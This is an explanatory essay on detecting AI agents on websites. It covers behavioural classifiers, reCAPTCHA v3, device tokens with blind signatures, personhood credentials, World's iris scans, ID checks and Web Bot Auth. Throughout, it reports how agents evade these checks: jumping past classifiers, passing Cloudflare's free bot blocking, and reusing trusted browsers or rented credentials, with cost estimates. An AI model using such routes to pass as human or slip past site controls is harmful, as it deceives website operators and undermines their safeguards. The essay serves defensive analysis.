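Behavioural checks rely on programs typing, scrolling and moving a pointer differently from people. Many ready-made agents still do. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI agents with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. The students' pointers moved continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse data told the students and the seven agents apart almost perfectly.

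The classifier did much worse on a task that was missing from its training data. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, dropped from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. In some of those errors, the classifier may have confused one agent with another, which matters less to a website than mistaking an agent for a person. Adding information about the browser kept the score above 0.93. Even then, the classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy, and a bot can post a comment in less time than that.

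These agents weren't trying to avoid detection. Ousat and colleagues cite earlier projects in which programs learned by trial and error to behave in ways that passed reCAPTCHA v3, at rates of up to 99.6%. So dedicated attackers had already defeated behaviour-based checks before general-purpose agents arrived.

Many detectors also have only two categories, human and bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such detectors, and three of them classed between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. When they added a third category for agents, their models caught every agent, even those that replayed recorded human mouse movements.

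That result is probably too good to rely on. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read articles, so the models may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart. Nearly half the sessions in the evasion test also seem to come from the recordings that supplied the training data. Two of the six authors work for a security company. The signal was a side effect of Playwright, the software that controlled the browser, which produces a different stream of events from a physical mouse. A change to that software could remove the signal without any progress in AI, much as moving a line in a CAPTCHA used to defeat a program written to solve it.

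### How well do the products on sale work?

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five detectors that work in the background, including the company's own product, Proof of Human. The detectors caught between 33% and 87% of bots, and Proof of Human scored highest. Each detector faced 150 sessions, but only 50 involved AI agents. Another 50 involved simple scripts, so a detector could have scored 33% by catching the scripts and missing everything else.

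Roundtable acknowledges that it didn't measure how often the detectors flag real people. A detector that called every visitor a bot would have scored 100%. If 100 of a site's 1,000 visitors were bots, a detector that caught 87% of them but also flagged 5% of people would stop 87 bots and 45 people. About a third of the visitors it turned away would be human.

The university study by Wang and colleagues is a better check because they weren't testing their own company's product. They turned on the AI bot blocking controls in Cloudflare's free plan, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The seventh, Manus, is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. The study didn't test Cloudflare's paid plans, which may detect bots better.

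### Accounts that can change hands

reCAPTCHA v3 also relies on something scarce, a browser and account with a history of ordinary use. This does make life harder for the commercial solving services. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, these services got past reCAPTCHA's older version every time but passed v3 only 23% of the time on average.

But people can pass accounts and browsers on to others. When an agent used a browser that Google already trusted, reCAPTCHA v3 accepted it regardless of which language model was in control. The choice of model affected only how often the agent completed the form. An attacker could also reuse the same trusted browser at no measurable extra cost per attempt. Better AI makes little difference to this part of the check, because the score depends on whose browser it is, even when someone else is using it.

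### Genuine devices and anonymous tokens

If accounts are too easy to transfer, a website can ask for evidence of a physical device. In *device attestation*, hardware in a phone or computer helps prove that the device is genuine, and the manufacturer vouches for it. Ousat and colleagues recommend attestation to stop attackers from moving trust between machines, but they leave its effect on attackers' costs to future research.

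On its own, attestation could help companies track a device across the web. Privacy Pass, a protocol for anonymous tokens, is designed to prevent this, and Apple's Private Access Tokens combine the two ideas:

1. The website asks the device for a token.
2. The device proves to its manufacturer that it is genuine.
3. An issuer that the website trusts signs a token without seeing it.
4. The device gives the signed token to the website, which checks the signature.

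The third step uses a *blind signature*. In one version, the issuer has a public exponent *e* and a secret exponent *d* that undo each other when everyone calculates modulo a large number *N*. The device picks a token *x* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer

*x* · *r*ᵉ (mod *N*).

The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns *x*ᵈ · *r*. The device divides by *r*, which leaves *x*ᵈ, a valid signature on *x*. Anyone can check the signature with *e*. The issuer never saw *x*, so it can't tell which device the token came from.

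The website receives only confirmation that the visitor has a genuine device. However, people with old, modified or unusual devices may be unable to get tokens, and manufacturers gain some control over who can use the web without trouble.

A token shows that a real phone took part, but not that a person was holding it. An attacker can buy phones or rent time on other people's, and the cost per token depends on how many tokens each phone is allowed. For example, a $73 phone that gets 100 tokens a day yields 36,500 in a year. That is $2 per 1,000 tokens before electricity, within the range that CAPTCHA-solving services charge. A limit of ten a day would raise the cost to $20 per 1,000 but would inconvenience people who visit many websites.

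### Personhood credentials

Someone with ten phones can still pass for ten people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets people show a website they are human without revealing who they are. The paper's authors include researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft.

The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace how the person uses it. The holder has a different pseudonym at each website, and the websites and the issuer can't connect these pseudonyms even if they work together.

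To get a credential, a person might appear at an office or present a physical document. A state could offer one to everybody with a tax number, for instance, so the system doesn't need to scan anyone's body. The person's phone then stores the credential. When a website asks for it, the phone produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. One way to make the pseudonym is to calculate

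pseudonym = *H*(*s*, *site*),

where *s* is a secret stored with the credential and *H* is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at a given site, but pseudonyms at different sites have no visible connection. This is close to what Manber wanted, because a site can see that the same credential is behind two sign-ups without learning whose it is.

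Adler and colleagues rely on AI being unable to convincingly pass for a person offline or break the best cryptography. Like a CAPTCHA, an in-person check assumes that AI lacks a certain ability, although that assumption is much safer for now. The cryptography is easier to repair than a CAPTCHA, since issuers can often move to longer keys.

The greater danger is that people will lend or sell their credentials. A credential shows that a person once enrolled, not that the same person is at the keyboard. Suppose an attacker can rent one for $20 and each site allows one account per credential. If the attacker uses it at only one site, the account costs $20, compared with less than a cent for getting past a CAPTCHA. But the attacker can use the same credential at other sites, and because sites can't connect the pseudonyms, a ban at one doesn't carry over to the rest. Across 100 sites, the rental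 costs 20 cents per account. That is still much more than getting past a CAPTCHA costs, but the privacy protection makes each account considerably cheaper.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that people have a choice and no single issuer controls access. This also weakens the limit, because someone who qualifies with five issuers could hold five credentials unless the issuers compare their lists. The main risks they name are unequal access, harm to free expression, the power of issuers and websites, and attacks or errors. The risk to free expression depends on what people believe as well as on the cryptography, because someone who doubts that the credential is anonymous may stay silent even if it is.

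### Scanning an iris

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, uses biometrics to establish that a person has not registered before. Its device, the Orb, photographs the person's face and irises before World issues a World ID (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*).

To confirm that somebody hasn't enrolled before, a system of this kind has to compare the new scan with all the earlier ones. If two different people match by mistake with probability *f*, a system with *N* people enrolled will wrongly turn away a newcomer with probability

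1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

Suppose *f* is one in a billion. The system would turn away about 1% of honest newcomers with ten million people enrolled, but 63% with a billion enrolled. A scanner that works very well in a trial can therefore still be far too inaccurate for the whole world.

Access also depends on where the scanners are. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reported in October 2026 that people still had to visit an Orb to prove they were human, even though the app was widely available. The privacy risk is unusually lasting because people can't change their irises the way they can change a stolen password.

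That month, World also made its ID available to Zoom's business customers so that people in video meetings could show they weren't deepfakes. It offered to put Orbs in clients' offices, where employees may find it hard to refuse a scan. According to Torpey, the first partners included Pantera Capital, which had bought World's digital currency, and Bain Capital, whose crypto arm had also bought it. Their participation is therefore weak evidence that companies without a stake in World want the product.

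After the scan, the main weakness is that an owner could let another person or a program use the ID, as with other personhood credentials. World could ask for a fresh look at the owner's face each time, but the camera would then have to tell a live face from a generated one, so the check would again depend on what AI can't do. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks that combine World's credentials with *liveness checks*, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera.

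### Identity documents and live video

Many banks check new customers by asking them to photograph an identity document and then take a selfie or join a video call. Software or an employee compares the two faces, and the customer may have to turn their head or follow some other instruction. This check assumes that a fraudster can't get a convincing document in another name, and that no program can produce a convincing face on live video.

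Video checks assume that programs can't convincingly imitate a person on camera, and similar assumptions behind CAPTCHAs have repeatedly failed. People have many reasons besides fraud to improve generated video, and a good enough program could imitate everything the check requires. Adler and colleagues list selfies and live video calls among methods that often fail against capable AI, exclude people or expose private information. They advise authorities to reconsider how much to trust selfies without further evidence.

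A bank can depend less on appearances by reading the chip in a modern passport, which carries a digital signature from the issuing state. A program that can draw a perfect passport still can't produce that signature. But the signature shows only that the document is genuine, so the bank must also decide whether the face on camera belongs to the passport's owner.

Of all these methods, document checks usually reveal the most about a customer, since the company learns their legal name and may keep a copy of the document, which a thief could steal. They also exclude people without identity documents. And someone paid to open an account for a criminal can pass every check using their own genuine documents.

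### Agents that work for real people

All of these checks grew out of the idea that website operators want human visitors and not programs. That idea no longer fits a customer who sends an AI agent to book a train ticket, which is a legitimate use of a program. Human visitors can also be a nuisance, such as a worker paid to open hundreds of accounts. Operators may care more about who is responsible for a visit than about whether a person or a program makes it.

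Some agents identify themselves. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes a protocol in which the company that operates an agent signs the agent's requests with a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website. The website that receives a request fetches the public key and checks the signature. Signatures expire, ideally within 24 hours, which limits how long a copied one is useful. If somebody steals the private key, the operator can only withdraw the public key and wait for other sites to detect the change.

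Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group that October. The group adopted the proposal on 1 September 2026, which makes it an official draft but not yet a finished standard.

Companies began using the standard before it was finished, but they use it inconsistently. OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep relying mainly on older checks. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests around 12 October, and that few were signed by the end of that month. Four of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested did not use the standard at all.

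Web Bot Auth does not depend on limits to what AI can do, but it does require operators to protect their keys and be willing to identify themselves to websites. A malicious operator can leave its requests unsigned. Honest agents can also go unnoticed. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) points out that some act inside the user's own browser, where a website may see only an ordinary logged-in customer. Detectors count only traffic that declares itself or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026), so machines' true share of web requests is probably higher than Rijo's figure of 57.4%.

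Even a valid signature doesn't solve Manber's problem, because it identifies the operator and not the user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that if thousands of people use one agent and one of them abuses a website, the site may have to block them all. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's answer is a *hashed user ID*, a scrambled code that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. This helps only if the operator stops banned users from opening new accounts, so it moves the problem from the website to the operator. A coalition is taking proposals on agent identity to the IETF, but its members were still unnamed in November 2026. According to Collins's *Keeping the internet authentic* (2026), Cloudflare is also working with browser makers on a protocol to verify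 legitimate visits by both people and agents.

Loosemore recommends that services also limit what any visitor can do. A shop can cap spending, ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase, send a receipt and make the purchase reversible. These measures still work when the shop can't tell whether a person or an agent is acting.

### How to tell when a bet has failed

The following events would be reasonable signs that a method's assumption no longer holds.

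| Method | What it assumes | What would show that it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour scores | Programs can't act like people in a browser | In an independent test on new tasks, ready-made agents pass about as often as people |
| Account and browser history | Attackers can't get many trusted accounts | Trusted accounts sell for less than attackers can earn with them |
| Device tokens | Attackers can't get many genuine devices | Sellers offer tokens in bulk at the price of CAPTCHA answers |
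| Personhood credentials | Each person has one and keeps it | Investigators can cheaply rent hundreds, or one person gets several from the same issuer |
| World ID | The Orb accepts only real, new eyes, and owners keep their IDs | Someone enrols twice or with artificial eyes, or investigators can cheaply rent many IDs |
| Documents with live video | Programs can't imitate a live face, and forgers can't get good documents | Generated faces pass a controlled test about as often as real ones, or forged documents regularly do |
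| Web Bot Auth | Operators protect their keys and control their users | Impostors sign requests with stolen keys, or signed agents cause as much abuse as unsigned ones |

When a verification method assumes that machines lack some ability, researchers can test that assumption in a laboratory and record the date of the result, as they did with CAPTCHAs. The tests of reCAPTCHA v3 were close to this kind of test, but researchers ran them on their own pages, and the results don't show how cheaply an attacker can buy a trusted account.

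Verification methods that rely on trusted accounts, device tokens or personhood credentials being scarce need to be tested by tracking what these sell for. Researchers could pose as customers every year, within the law and with the issuers' consent, using the approach Motoyama and colleagues took to study the market for CAPTCHA answers. If a price fell, websites would know that the method was weakening before it stopped working. Without such checks, when no rental market for a credential is known, we can't tell whether few owners are willing to lend theirs or nobody has looked for a market.
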